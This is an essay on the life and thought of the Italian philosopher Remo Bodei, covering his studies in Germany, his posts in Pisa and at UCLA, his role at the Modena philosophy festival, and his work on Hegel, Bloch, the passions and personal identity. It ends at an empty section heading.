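# Remo Bodei: the career and ideas of an Italian philosopher

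## From Cagliari to Pisa, Germany, Los Angeles and the Modena festival

Remo Bodei (Cagliari 1938 – Pisa 2019) was an Italian historian of philosophy who became known for a study of Hegel and later wrote about the passions, personal identity, everyday things and power. He taught in Pisa for most of his life, and later also in Los Angeles. From 2001 until his death he chaired the scientific committee of the festivalfilosofia, a yearly festival of public philosophy lectures in Modena, Carpi and Sassuolo.

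### Study in Pisa and Germany

The fullest account of Bodei's early career is in *Personlige skæbner*, an introduction to him that the Danish scholar Jens Viggo Nielsen wrote soon after September 2003. Bodei took his degree at the University of Pisa in 1961 and then went to Germany, to Freiburg and Tübingen. In 1965 he returned to Pisa to work for the advanced diploma of the Scuola Normale Superiore, a selective public college and research school that is separate from the university, though its students also take the university's degree. He then went to Heidelberg. *Bodei, Remo*, from the Mantua literature festival Festivaletteratura, gives a slightly different order, with the diploma before all the German stays, which were funded by scholarships. Nielsen's order is probably safer because he gives a year for the return to Pisa.

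In Freiburg, Bodei attended lectures by Eugen Fink, the last assistant of Edmund Husserl. Husserl had founded phenomenology, the close description of how things appear in experience before anyone applies a theory to them. Fink moved away from his teacher's interest in pure consciousness and lectured on death, work, domination, love and play as the basic phenomena of human life. Bodei, who was trained in the history of philosophy, could have learned from him that philosophy can also start from things everybody knows. Bodei never wrote a book on Fink, and it is hard to say how much he took from him.

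Bodei wrote a book on Ernst Bloch, whom he heard in Tübingen. Bloch was an unorthodox Marxist, by then in his late seventies, who had left East Germany in 1961. His main subject was hope, and his central term was "concrete utopia". Farnesi Camellone, in *Utopia e possibilità oggettivo-reale in Ernst Bloch*, defends this idea against readers who take it for fantasy, arguing that a utopia is concrete when people's wishes connect with tendencies already at work in the world. Bodei could learn from Bloch to look for what past thinkers had hoped for and left unfinished.

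In Heidelberg, Bodei worked with Dieter Henrich and followed the courses of Karl Löwith and of Hans-Georg Gadamer, the philosopher of interpretation. Henrich was a historian of German idealism, the movement that runs from Kant's successors to Hegel, and he read its authors for arguments that one could still test. Bodei could learn from him both the texts and the habit of analysing them. Henrich's best-known argument is that self-awareness cannot come from turning one's attention inwards, because a person who does so must already know that what she finds there is herself. Bodei later wrote a book on personal identity.

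Löwith, who had studied under Heidegger and spent the Nazi years in exile, warned that the modern faith in progress is a leftover of the biblical expectation of salvation. It still sees history as moving in a straight line towards redemption, but without God. In *Conversa amb Giacomo Marramao*, the Italian philosopher Giacomo Marramao says this line is too continuous and objects that Löwith does not always distinguish messianism, the wait for a redeemer, from eschatology, the doctrine of the last things. Even with that correction, Löwith's argument conflicts with Bloch's. A student who moved from Tübingen to Heidelberg in the 1960s first heard Bloch defend hope as a kind of knowledge, then heard Löwith explain it as theology without God. Bodei was still working on the question in 1997, when he published *Se la storia ha un senso* ("If history has a meaning").

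### Posts, translations and honours

Bodei taught history and the writing of the history of philosophy at the Scuola Normale from 1969 until, by Nielsen's dates, 1993. In 1971 he qualified as a university lecturer and also began teaching the history of philosophy at the University of Pisa. The university made him a full professor in 1981, and he headed its philosophy institute from 1984 to 1987.

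Bodei's first major book, *Sistema ed epoca in Hegel*, came out in 1975. From 1977 to 1979 he held a Humboldt fellowship, a German grant for foreign researchers, at the Hegel Archive in Bochum, where scholars prepare the critical edition of Hegel's works. He was a visiting fellow at King's College, Cambridge, in the summer of 1980, and also a visiting professor in Brussels, Girona, Ottawa, Toronto, New York and Mexico City. In the autumn of 2012 he was a fellow at Columbia University, where, according to the Italian Academy's *Remo Bodei*, he worked on how citizens remake their consciousness after a regime falls.

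Sources appear to give contradictory dates for Bodei's time at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). According to Nielsen, he was there often and for long periods from 1992 as "Recurrent Visiting Professor". *Remo Bodei* (2004), a curriculum vitae for a conference held by the Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, Germany's federal agency for civic education, gives him the same title. But the *Remo Bodei* published by the CCCB, a cultural centre in Barcelona where he lectured, dates his UCLA professorship from 2006. *L'epoca delle passioni inattese* (Taglioli, 2011), an interview with him, also gives 2006, but describes him as a visiting professor who still held his chair at Pisa.

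Both dates are probably right. Bodei visited regularly from 1992 and took up a more settled post in 2006. The type of post is less clear. Taglioli describes it as "visiting", but others call him simply "professor", including the University of Pisa's *Remo Bodei*, from about 2017, which lists him as professor at UCLA and emeritus at Pisa.

Alongside all this he put a great deal of German philosophy into Italian. According to an agency obituary that Blitz Quotidiano reprinted, he had translated the life of Hegel by Karl Rosenkranz, a follower of Hegel and his first biographer, before his own Hegel book appeared. He translated Bloch's commentary on Hegel and the Renaissance part of Bloch's lectures on the history of philosophy, and in 1994 he brought out the Italian edition of Bloch's main work, *The Principle of Hope*. He also translated or edited:

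- Hegel himself;
- Franz Rosenzweig, the Jewish philosopher who began with a study of Hegel and the state;
- Theodor Adorno and Siegfried Kracauer, two critics of mass culture;
- Hans Blumenberg, a historian of ideas and metaphors;
- Michel Foucault, the one Frenchman in the group.

Rosenkranz, Rosenzweig, Bloch and Adorno all wrote books on Hegel and disagreed about him, so this work bore directly on Bodei's research. He directed a series on aesthetics for the publisher il Mulino and another on twentieth-century ideas for Laterza, and helped edit journals in Italy and abroad. Nielsen put the number of his articles at more than 400, called the output almost monstrous, and admitted to knowing only a fairly small part of it.

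Italy made Bodei a Grande Ufficiale, a high rank in its order of merit, and France made him a knight of the Palmes Académiques, an order for services to education. He was also a member of the Accademia dei Lincei, the Italian national academy, as the Fondazione di Sardegna's *Remo Bodei. La vita e le opere* (2020) records. His last book, *Dominio e sottomissione*, a history of domination from ancient slavery to artificial intelligence, won the Pisa national literary prize for non-fiction in 2019.

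### The festival

Bodei's public work centred on Modena and began there before the festival. Michelina Borsari became scientific director of the Fondazione San Carlo, a cultural foundation in Modena, in 1987. Martelli (2025), in *Le mille vite di Michelina Borsari*, describes factory workers and clerks who spent their evenings there reading and translating German sociologists not yet published in Italian. In 1995 Borsari set up a doctoral school for the study of culture at the foundation, and Bodei sat on its scientific committee. Its teachers came from universities such as the Sorbonne, Stanford and UCLA and worked with townspeople as well as students. The festival later did this on a larger scale, bringing well-known scholars to speak to non-specialists.

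In Madrid in November 1999, Bodei told González, Fernández and Vaello (2000), in *Entrevista con Remo Bodei*, that the technical side of philosophy matters, but that the essential part is to think about what concerns everyone, and so to throw light on what would otherwise be "una vida con piloto automático", a life on autopilot. He thought that children were also suited to philosophy because of their capacity for wonder. At the Mantua literature festival in 2003, he used Roberto Rossellini's film about Socrates to try to explain to children how Socrates drew ideas out of people by questioning them.

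The festivalfilosofia opened in 2001. It runs for three days each September in the three towns, and every edition has a single theme, such as life in 2003, glory in 2014, competition in 2016 and the person in 2019. Speakers lecture in squares, churches and palaces. In *Remo Bodei ha lasciato andare la gomena della vita*, the philosopher Francesca Rigotti (2019) remembers the thousands of plastic chairs in Modena's main square under a blazing sun. Nielsen put the 2003 audience at 30,000 over the three days. The speakers that year included the sociologist Richard Sennett, the anthropologist Jack Goody and the philosophers Agnes Heller, Peter Sloterdijk and Slavoj Žižek.

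The festival's programme could be demanding. Some of the lectures take the audience through a single classic. The festivalfilosofia's *Educazione filosofica*, a selection of past lectures, includes one on Kant's *Perpetual Peace*, one on Marx's *Capital*, and Bodei's own on Hegel's *Phenomenology of Spirit*, which he gave in Sassuolo on 14 September 2014. Bodei approached the *Phenomenology*, among the hardest books in the canon, through the single problem of recognition, which is how a person comes to count as a person to someone else.

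Borsari probably conceived and ran the festival, while Bodei presided over its scholarly side from the first edition. The University of Bologna called her the festival's "ideatrice", the person who conceived it, in *Storia del festivalfilosofia di Modena, Carpi e Sassuolo* (2016), its announcement of a talk by her in February 2017. Martelli writes that she created the festival's consortium in 2001, after a split in the San Carlo circle, and directed it until 2016, when Daniele Francesconi took over. Rigotti, however, calls the festival Bodei's brilliant invention, including its name. Rigotti and Martelli were both writing obituaries, and obituarists are generous to their subjects, so neither account would settle the question alone. But the Bologna announcement dates from Borsari's lifetime, and the Fondazione di Sardegna, at an event in Bodei's honour, credited him only with presiding over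 the scientific committee from 2001 to 2019.

From 2006 he did a similar job in Carrara, the marble town on the Tuscan coast, as scientific director of "Convivere" ("living together"), also until 2019. Rigotti recalls that he would turn up at festivals and conferences with a limp or an arm in a sling, when others would have stayed at home, and that he used to say "Sono coriaceo" ("I am tough as leather").

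Rigotti raises the question of whether the festival changed how people think outside the square. She asks, in disbelief, whether the people who sat on those chairs in the name of Socrates, Kant and Arendt will really go and vote for populists who promise to put "our own" first. She offers no figures, and even figures would be hard to interpret, because people who give up a September weekend to hear about Kant have selected themselves. If they did vote differently from their neighbours, the lectures might not be the reason. The 30,000 visitors in 2003 are good evidence of demand for the lectures, but not of their effect on anyone's politics.

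### The 2020 edition and the book on Leopardi

Bodei died in Pisa on 7 November 2019. A month later the Scuola Normale held a commemoration. The speakers included the school's director and the philosopher Roberto Esposito, as well as Francesconi, who by then directed the festival. The festival's theme in September 2020 was machines, a main subject of Bodei's last book, and the organisers dedicated the whole programme to his thought, as the regional employers' association, Confindustria Emilia, reported in *Festivalfilosofia 2020* (2020). The lectures were held live in the three towns during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, with compulsory online booking.

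One more book followed, *Leopardi e la filosofia*, which collects nine pieces on Giacomo Leopardi (1798–1837), the poet whose enormous notebook, the *Zibaldone*, is also a work of philosophy. Gaspare Polizzi edited it with Gabriella Giglioni, Bodei's widow, as he describes in *Remo Bodei* (2022). The earliest piece goes back to a 1992 lecture. Four were previously unpublished, and they trace Bodei's later career fairly well: the opening address to a 2017 Leopardi conference in Recanati, notes for lectures at UCLA in 2007 and 2012, the transcript of a 2008 festival lecture in Sassuolo, and a 2015 essay on the loss of the future.

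Bodei, who was not a Leopardi specialist, admired Leopardi for keeping poetry and philosophy apart, which in his view the German metaphysicians had failed to do, and for seeing that each needs the other. In the key text, a notebook entry of October 1821, Leopardi writes that anyone who has never known imagination, enthusiasm or strong passions can only be half a philosopher. He reasons that passions and illusions belong to the system of nature, so even the coldest reasoner will misunderstand that system without having experienced them. He does not claim that the heart sees more truly than the intellect. Bodei places this idea in a long Italian tradition that he calls the "critique of impure reason", a play on Kant's title. He argues that its thinkers did their best work on questions that touch most people, where reason runs up against desire, custom and politics. He had put forward the same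 view of philosophy in Madrid, and here he presents it as part of an Italian tradition.

Bodei therefore rejects the usual labels for Leopardi, arguing that he was neither an irrationalist nor a progressive nor, strictly speaking, a nihilist. An obvious difficulty is Leopardi's remark, in a letter of 1827, that in metaphysics and morals reason can only destroy, never build. Polizzi points out that Leopardi was citing the sceptic Pierre Bayle to answer the charge that his own principles were all negative. This supports Bodei's case against "irrationalist", since it takes reason to refute a false belief, but it gives less support to his case against "nihilist".

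Elsewhere Bodei seems to stretch the text. He finds a protest against the machines that put weavers out of work in the *Palinodia*, a late satire in which Leopardi pretends to take back his pessimism. He compares it with the economist Sismondi's argument, made in 1819, that technical progress causes unemployment because industry comes to produce more than most people can afford to buy. But the weavers come from Bodei's knowledge of the period. The lines that Polizzi prints from the poem mock the idea that comfort is progress by promising softer clothes, handsomer sofas and new kinds of cooking pot.

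In his 2015 essay, Bodei discusses young people in Italy. He writes that individual happiness has become separated from collective happiness, and that people who no longer expect anything from heaven or history can invest only in their own lifespan. They farm the present intensively for quick returns and leave the future a desert. He contrasts this with Leopardi's remark, in a note from 1825, that every moment of thought is also in some way an act of desire and hope. Bodei advises people to pause at intervals and deliberately reconnect the past and future, because otherwise they drift.

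## Hegel, utopia and the passions

Bodei's *Sistema ed epoca in Hegel* (1975) is about the puzzle of how a philosophy can belong to its own time and still outlast it. In the preface to his *Philosophy of Right* (1820), Hegel wrote that philosophy is its own time grasped in thought, and that it can no more go beyond its world than a person can jump over his own time. Yet he also expected readers to go on learning from Plato, and presumably from himself, though a philosophy that belonged wholly to its period should die with it. Bodei uses "system" for Hegel's ordered body of thought and "epoch" for the historical period it tries to grasp.

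### The owl and the mole

Many Italian scholars of the time dealt with the puzzle by giving up on Hegel's system. Bodei later said, in a passage Giovanni Ghiselli quotes in Bibliomanie's *Presentazione del libro di Remo Bodei La civetta e la talpa*, that he was writing against an "invertebrate" historicism that had nuance but no structure and explained Hegel by the pikes of the French Revolution or the policies of the Prussian government. If ideas only reflect events, it hardly matters whether Hegel's arguments are good. Other readers had broken the system up and kept the parts they liked, such as the aesthetics or the logic. Bodei thought this lost the point, because he took Hegel's idealism to be the view that finite things have no reality apart from their relation to the whole. On that view, a part of the system means little by itself.

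Bodei's answer to the puzzle uses two of Hegel's images. The famous one, from the same preface, is the owl of Minerva, which begins its flight only at dusk. People can survey a form of life as a whole once it is failing, because they no longer take it for granted. Hegel believed that he lived at such a moment, when private interests were prevailing over common ones and everyone wanted "a slice of heaven" on earth. Bodei compares him with Aristotle, who drew his philosophy together as classical Athens was ending. Hegel did not think he was the last philosopher, and Bodei remarks that he would have been mad to think so.

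The mole comes from *Hamlet*, where the prince calls his father's ghost "old mole" as it moves about under the stage. At the end of his lectures on the history of philosophy, Hegel borrows the phrase for the spirit of history, which burrows until the crust of the earth gives way. Bodei writes that philosophy seems to see without acting, and history to act without seeing. He uses the mole for changes that people bring about, mostly because existing institutions no longer meet their needs, without knowing where those changes will lead.

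According to *In memoriam* (2019), by the Padua Hegel scholars at hegelpd, Bodei concluded that philosophy is both its own time and the overcoming of it. To understand an age, a thinker has to make it an object of study, and someone who has done that no longer simply lives in it. Hegel makes a similar point in the introduction to his lectures, where he says that a philosophy has no content except that of its time, but that the knowledge of this content is new. Once people have that knowledge, their world is no longer the one they set out to describe. Thought can therefore go beyond its time without predicting what comes next.

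This is a good answer to how a philosophy can outlast its period, but it is less help to someone who has to act. If philosophy understands a period only as it ends, as the image of the owl implies, a German deciding in 1789 whether to support the Revolution could have learned from it only that it was too early to say. The image of the mole offers no guidance either, because the mole digs without seeing where it is going. Bloch similarly complained that Hegel treats knowledge as recollection and so always looks backwards.

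The Padua scholars also credit Bodei with showing how much Hegel's thought owed to mathematics, natural science and the new science of economics, which earlier readers had largely neglected. The *Science of Logic* contains long notes on the differential calculus, and in the *Philosophy of Right* Hegel praises Smith, Say and Ricardo for finding laws in a mass of accidents. These debts support Bodei's case, because they show that the "time" Hegel tried to grasp included methods of calculation and the workings of markets as well as revolutions and governments. The claim to novelty is weaker for economics, since Georg Lukács had already made economics central to his 1948 book on the young Hegel.

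In 2014 Bodei republished the book as *La civetta e la talpa* ("The owl and the mole"), with the old title as a subtitle. He wrote in the introduction that he had enlarged it by more than a third and rethought it, and he reviewed what had changed since 1975 in the world and in Hegel scholarship. He still defended Hegel's system but noted that it starts from the absolute primacy of the West, whose energy, in Hegel's view, had won it mastery of the world. A reader who rejects that premise needs another way of fitting the world's histories together, and Bodei had found one in Bloch.

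### Several times at once

In *Heritage of Our Times* (1935), Bloch tried to explain why the Nazis had won over so many farmers, young people and impoverished members of the middle class. He argued that people who live in the same year do not all live in the same time, a condition he called "non-contemporaneity". A farmer's work, loyalties and grievances might come from an older economy. The Marxists dismissed such loyalties and grievances as leftovers that progress would clear away, and so left them for the Nazis to exploit. In the 1950s Bloch extended the idea to world history, which he described as a "multiversum" with several times running at once and at different speeds. He compared it to a geometry in which the measure of space varies from place to place.

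Bodei took the word as the title of his book on Bloch, *Multiversum* (1979, with a new edition in 1983). The idea lets a historian say that India or Africa has a history of its own, and is not merely at an earlier stage of Europe's. The magazine Doppiozero quotes the philosopher Vittorio Morfino, who wants to give up the idea that any one time is the measure of the rest, and then asks how so many independent voices can belong to one history. Bloch knew this problem, and his solution was a common goal, a humane world that does not exist anywhere yet. Readers who keep the variety but drop the goal lose much of the politics. Farnesi Camellone (2019) sees this risk in the English-language reception of Bloch, in *Ungleichzeitigkeit e Vor-Schein nella filosofia politica del primo Bloch*.

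Bloch's theory of history sets a goal that nobody has reached, so it depends on hope being reasonable. Bodei was cautious about this, and called his introduction to the 1994 Italian edition of *The Principle of Hope* "Ombre sulla speranza" ("Shadows over hope"). He wrote there that hope is by its nature exposed "to uncertainty and disappointment", a passage Francesca Brezzi quotes in an editorial for Bruzzone, Carbone and Colagrossi (2019), in *Ernst Bloch e il principio utopico ieri e oggi*. Bloch had accepted this point in his inaugural lecture at Tübingen in 1961, where he said that a hope that could not be disappointed would not be hope. But three years before the Bloch edition, Bodei had published a long book whose hero, Spinoza, thought people would be better off without hope.

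### Fear, hope and power

*Geometria delle passioni* (1991) is a study of the passions, more than 500 pages long, that covers fear, hope and happiness and their political use. Bodei distinguished passions from emotions and feelings in a 2011 interview with Taglioli. He described passions as movements of the mind that people undergo but that also drive them to act. "Emotions" are the same movements as early modern writers described them, as forces with an intensity and a direction, on the model of mechanics. "Feelings" are passions that have been softened and worked over, and the word came into fashion in the eighteenth century, particularly with Rousseau. The three words therefore mark three periods in how Europeans have talked about their inner lives, more than three kinds of mental state, and would be of little use to a psychologist looking for a classification.

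Bodei takes the same historical approach to the opposition between reason and passion, in which passion is usually seen as a disturbance and reason, backed by the will, has to restore order. According to Cerrato (2011), in *Le passioni e le alternative del moderno*, Bodei holds that this conflict reflects the social condition of modern people rather than a fact of nature. They have grown isolated from and indifferent to one another, and make up for it by acquiring things. Yet Bodei told Taglioli that the contrast had accompanied philosophy since Plato, which is hard to reconcile with a modern origin. The two statements are compatible if the contrast is ancient but its most rigid form is modern. On this reading, Plato's divided soul was one theory among others, and seventeenth-century writers such as Descartes made the division seem part of human nature.

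If passion is not simply the absence of reason, we should be able to explain how it works. In the *Ethics*, Spinoza defines hope as an unsteady joy and fear as an unsteady sadness, both arising from the idea of something whose outcome we doubt. A patient waiting for a test result feels both, because if she hopes for a good result she can also imagine a bad one, and vice versa. Once the result arrives, her hope turns into confidence or her fear into despair. Bodei calls hope and fear "passions of expectation". He thought they were becoming more common because a consumer society teaches people to want goods that are always just out of reach, and to feel inadequate in the meantime.

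Rulers can use this kind of uncertainty, because people who are anxious about the future respond to threats of punishment and promises of reward, in this life or the next. Hobbes thought that fear had a civilising effect, because people who are afraid of each other start to calculate, make agreements and accept a sovereign. Spinoza agreed with Hobbes about what fear is, but thought it could keep order only for a while, because the government and the people fear each other. Subjects who live in fear are never content and eventually revolt, while a ruler who feels threatened governs erratically and makes revolt more likely. As Bodei presents him, Spinoza thought hope was no safer, because people who expect a better life from God or a leader put up with the one they have.

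Spinoza's political remedy, in the unfinished *Political Treatise*, was a constitution that divides power so that each part checks the others. Citizens then have less to fear or hope for from any one ruler's moods.

### The Jacobins

Bodei contrasts Spinoza with the French Revolution. Gustave Le Bon, Georges Lefebvre and other earlier writers had studied the fear of those years mainly as panic spreading through crowds. Bodei was interested in the fear that the government organised. He calls the part on the Revolution "The Great Hope" in the English translation, perhaps in answer to Lefebvre's book on the Great Fear of 1789.

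For Hobbes, reason puts an end to fear. Cerrato explains that the Jacobins made reason and fear reinforce each other, so that the more terror spread, the further the rule of reason could reach. In February 1794 Robespierre told the Convention that virtue is powerless without terror, and that terror is disastrous without virtue. Montesquieu had regarded fear among the people as the mark of a despot. Under the Jacobins it became a public service, with offices, procedures and agents all over the country. The Jacobins assumed that an official who was afraid knew he was doing his job badly, and they considered those who used terror purely for the common good to be the truly virtuous. Executions took place in public, as a kind of surgery in which the nation cut off its diseased parts.

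Hope was as necessary to the Jacobins as fear. Liberal thinkers tended to trust the cool passions, above all self-interest, because people can calculate with them. The Jacobins appealed to hot ones such as fraternity and love of country, and asked citizens to give up their own happiness for that of a regenerated humanity. Spinoza had regarded virtue as part of a happy life that few people would achieve, but the Jacobins made virtue everyone's duty and postponed the happiness. Hope and fear became so closely linked that the law of 22 Prairial, passed in June 1794, counted people who had tried to spread discouragement among the enemies of the people, for whom the only penalty was death.

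Bodei's account is persuasive about what the Jacobins said they were doing, but it explains less well why the Terror happened. France was also fighting a foreign war and a civil one, and a frightened government might have killed many people without any theory of virtue. The theory probably made the killing hard to stop, because if fear in an official is evidence of guilt, a frightened official cannot show that he is innocent.

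### Snowshoes

In private life, too, Bodei looked for a way out that did not rely on willpower, and he found it in Spinoza's claim that a passion changes when a person understands its causes. Cerrato gives the example of sadness. Nobody can avoid it or simply decide to be cheerful, but with time and patience a sad person can work out its causes and so learn more about herself and the world.

This is possible, Bodei argues, because people in the grip of a passion take a part for the whole. A single event stands for everything, and they feel its full weight, often as if someone were persecuting them. He explained the remedy to Taglioli by comparing it to snowshoes, which keep a walker from sinking by spreading the same weight over a larger surface. We sink if all our passions press only on ourselves or our own social group. They become bearable when we see them in a wider setting and can tell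 one thing from another. A man who has lost his job may take it as a verdict on his whole life. If he learns that the firm had been losing money for years and that half his town is in the same position, he will still be angry and afraid, but about something definite.

But people often understand a passion perfectly well and still feel it. Spinoza says in the fourth part of the *Ethics* that only a stronger affect can overcome an affect, and that knowledge of good and evil has no power over the passions except as an affect. Bodei replies that knowledge and passion should not be separated in the first place. He uses Spinoza's term *amor intellectualis*, intellectual love, for an understanding that a person also feels. This answers the objection in principle, though it makes the remedy harder to achieve, because a friend can tell the man without a job the facts about his firm but cannot give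 him the love of understanding them.

In the same year Bodei published *Ordo amoris*, on Augustine, who had also stopped relying on the will. Bodei told l'Unità (*Eternità e tempo nel grande teologo*, 1994) that Augustine saw that the will cannot settle its own conflicts and needs something stronger, which is love. Augustine understood love as the power to direct the will towards what deserves it, not as a romantic disorder. Love can also forgive, which changes the meaning of the past without changing what happened. Augustine and Spinoza both expect love to bring order, but Augustine's citizens are fully at peace only in the City of God, after history has ended, and have to live in hope until then, whereas Spinoza looks for happiness within a single lifetime.

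### Anger and indignation

Bodei's later book *Ira* (2011) tests these ideas on anger, which looks like the clearest case of passion against reason. When newspapers report that a man has killed his wife "for trivial reasons", Bodei (2013) replies in the introduction to the Spanish edition, *La ira*, that the reasons look trivial only if one compares the act with the last quarrel. Anger has a cumulative logic, in which years of frustrations and disappointments converge on the nearest target. This explains the excess without excusing it. Such anger makes the same mistake as before, treating one event as if it stood for many, so spreading the weight would mean separating the grievances again and asking which of them involve the other person.

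Anger is hot, brief, hard to hide and unplanned, while hatred is usually cold and calculated, and people nurse it for years. Bodei holds that anger cannot exist alongside fear, whereas someone who hates and fears a powerful enemy will hide the hatred and wait. He also distinguishes resentment, which is anger that has found no outlet and ferments. In the interview with Taglioli he was less careful and called hatred itself stagnant anger, which blurs the line between hatred and resentment.

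Spinoza counted anger and hatred among the sad passions, which lower our power to live. Bodei agrees that they do, but says Spinoza overlooked the pleasure in them. Aristotle had noticed it in the *Rhetoric*, where he observed that an angry person enjoys imagining revenge. Misers and envious people have their own consolations. This matters for the remedy, because people who partly enjoy a passion have a motive for not understanding it.

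Western thinkers have disagreed about anger for over two thousand years. One tradition, going back to Aristotle, accepts just anger and condemns only the habit of flying into a rage, while the other, which includes the Stoics, rejects anger altogether. On political anger, Bodei sides with Aristotle. He credits Aristotle with the saying that to remove anger is to cut the nerves of the soul, and he calls indignation at injustice a noble form of anger that cannot and should not disappear.

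Bodei was speaking in 2011, when Stéphane Hessel, a French Resistance veteran in his nineties, had a bestseller with *Indignez-vous!* ("Be indignant!") and Egyptians had just held a "day of anger" in Cairo. Following Peter Sloterdijk, Bodei described revolutionary movements as "banks" in which people deposit their anger for leaders to spend. Western democracies no longer have large common aims, he said, so their anger achieves nothing and comes out in private quarrels. Where oppression is still strong, indignation can lead to "complete" political acts.

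"Complete" was too hopeful. The Egyptians brought down their president that February, but in July 2013 the army removed his elected successor and took control. Indignation was probably necessary to bring down the president, but it was not enough to secure a constitution. Spinoza would have expected this. He defined indignation as hatred towards someone who has harmed another person and called it always bad, but he also recognised, in the *Political Treatise*, that it makes subjects unite against a government. Bodei agrees that indignation is powerful, but he thinks better of it than Spinoza did.

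That opinion depends on keeping indignation apart from hatred, which can also unite people. Rigotti points out, in her account of Bodei's work on the passions, that it is much easier to unite a group against someone than for something, and that demagogues have always used this. The snowshoe image could help to tell the two apart, although Bodei did not use it for this purpose. He said that one's own social group, like the self, is too small a surface for the passions. Indignation would then be anger at a wrong no matter who suffers it, and anger felt only when the victims belong to one's own group would be closer to hatred, even if the complaint is just.

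### Is hope a political good?

Donatelli (2019), in *Paura e speranza*, objects to *Geometria delle passioni* that politics may also need hope, another passion that Spinoza distrusted. In Bodei's history, fear is Hobbes's passion, hope is a Christian virtue, and the Jacobins combined the two. Donatelli replies that the Jacobins lost but left behind the hope for a better world, which democracy cannot do without. He also thinks that hope has another source, independent of Christianity and the Revolution, in Ralph Waldo Emerson and John Stuart Mill. Both were perfectionists, who thought people should keep developing what is best in themselves. Someone who hopes in their way wants to become better and to live among others who can do the same. Because she has no final state of humanity in view, she has no reason to sacrifice anyone to it.

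Spinoza gives the objection some support. In the *Political Treatise* he writes that a free people is guided more by hope than by fear, because it is trying to live, while a conquered people is guided more by fear, because it is trying only to avoid death. He therefore did not treat hope and fear as politically equal, even though he traced both to doubt. In the *Ethics* he allows that both do more good than harm as long as most people do not live by reason. Hope's origin in doubt shows that it is unstable, but not that it is as harmful as fear. Citizens would have no reason to vote if they were certain about the future.

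Bodei did not hold to the strict view either. In 1994 he presented Bloch's defence of hope to Italian readers, including its darker side, and by 2015 he was worried about young Italians who expected nothing from history. His case against hope is strongest when people wait for someone else to bring about the future, or when a government may punish them for doubting that it will come. It is much weaker when people help bring about what they hope for and can give it up if it turns out badly.

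## Personal identity, things and limits

Bodei opens *Destini personali* ("Personal destinies", 2002) by asking how a consciousness can recognise its own continuity in a body that never stops changing. People who look back remember themselves with a different face, other thoughts and other feelings, yet are sure that they are remembering themselves. People who hope or fear for their future also take it for granted that they will still be themselves when it arrives.

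Nielsen, who wrote his essay mainly to introduce the book, counted 110 pages of endnotes out of 402. The first half covers how European thinkers have explained the self. The second examines what Bodei calls the colonisation of consciousness, in which political movements and other collective powers shape people's inner lives and take over the work of forming a self.

### Between Locke and Schopenhauer

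As long as people believed in an immortal soul that stayed the same whatever happened to the body, the puzzle of personal identity hardly arose. Bodei calls this a "vertical" view of the self and thinks Descartes still held it. John Locke replaced it with a "horizontal" one in a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. For Locke, a person is the same person as far back as her consciousness reaches. Memory ties her to what she has done and expectation to what she will do, and she has to make a coherent life out of both in the time she has.

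Thomas Reid found a flaw in Locke's rule. Suppose a schoolmaster flogs a boy for robbing an orchard. The boy grows up to be an officer who captures an enemy flag, and the officer later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging, while the general remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the flogging. By Locke's rule, the general is the same person as the officer, and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

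A Danish journal printed a chapter of *Destini personali* alongside the essay by Nielsen. In it, Bodei admits that Locke's theory leads to paradoxes of this kind, but he thinks it survived them because it gave liberals and democrats an individual who could have rights. That explains why the idea mattered but doesn't show that it is true. But Bodei also regards personal identity as something people construct out of their bodies, their upbringing and many accidents, and a construction can hold together more or less well. On that view, the general is only weakly connected to the boy, which is odd but not contradictory.

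Schopenhauer is the book's other pole. He held that a will without reason or goal drives everything people do, and that consciousness is only a surface effect of it. Someone who looks inside herself for an "I" therefore finds nothing solid. Bodei puts Marx and Freud on this side too, because they also looked for forces that act on the self without its awareness. Late in the nineteenth century, the French psychologists Théodule Ribot, Pierre Janet and Alfred Binet gave the idea some clinical support by suggesting that the self is a compound that can break into parts.

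Like Schopenhauer, Nietzsche saw chaotic forces beneath consciousness. But he thought of the body as an "aristocracy of cells", in which some forces command others, so he believed strong individuals could give the chaos a form of their own. Proust is closer to Locke because he still trusted memory to unify a scattered life, a trust Pirandello did not share. The hero of Pirandello's novel *One, No One and One Hundred Thousand* learns from his wife that his nose tilts to one side, and realises that each person he knows has been dealing with a different man. Bodei takes from Pirandello and Nietzsche the idea that being several people is not only a misfortune, because a person has some choice about how to express it.

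He had already studied an earlier stage of this history in *Scomposizioni* ("Decompositions", 1987), on the Germany of Goethe's time. According to a 2017 review of the enlarged edition, also titled *Scomposizioni* and published in *Materialismo Storico*, the book starts from a fragment by Hegel about people whose old way of life no longer satisfies them. Most treat its limits as unalterable, but poets and scholars want to get past them and are tempted either to use violence or to withdraw into themselves. Bodei's examples are Hölderlin, whose heroes confront the world, and Novalis, who turns inward.

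### Crowds and leaders

The second half of *Destini personali* begins with Gustave Le Bon's *Psychologie des foules* (1895). Le Bon argued that a crowd is more than the sum of its members and has its own psychology. Each person relates to it as a cell does to a body, and it responds to fear, anger, hunger or hope, but not to argument. He thought democracy made crowds unavoidable because it levelled the old hierarchies and encouraged everyone to want autonomy. In his view, an elite or a leader had to take control to prevent anarchy. To do this, according to Georges Sorel, the theorist of political myth, rulers need a kind of "myth machine" to tell people how to behave now, what to hope for and which glorious past to revere.

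Le Bon's account of why leaders want crowds does not explain why people want leaders. As Nielsen reconstructs it, Bodei's explanation depends on the first half of the book. The self that Nietzsche and Pirandello described needs constant effort to hold itself together. Someone who joins a mass movement can stop making that effort and gains a strong identity as a member of a nation or party with a destiny. She also lets the leader think for her, and the Italian word for a leader, *capo*, also means "head". In 2011 Bodei told Taglioli that fanatical love of a leader was a crutch for a weak self. He added that it had not ended with the dictatorships and that populist leaders and popes attract it too.

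Hitler and Mussolini both learned from Le Bon, but Bodei does not consider Le Bon a forerunner of fascism. He also does not think that either dictator colonised anyone completely, because a leader who wants followers to believe in him has to appeal to some freedom they still have, even if only to trick them into giving it up.

This is a plausible account of what fascism offered to people who were unsure of themselves, but it is harder to say how many such people there were. Novels and philosophy are weak evidence for the inner lives of millions. People also joined the party for ordinary reasons, such as needing a party card to get a public job, which was a requirement by the mid-1930s.

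Bodei believed that colonisation continues in democracies by gentler means. He wrote about the marketing of identity, and remarked that the World Wide Web encourages each user to feel like the centre of the world. Nielsen regrets that Bodei did not develop these ideas further, especially about the media.

### The I and the We

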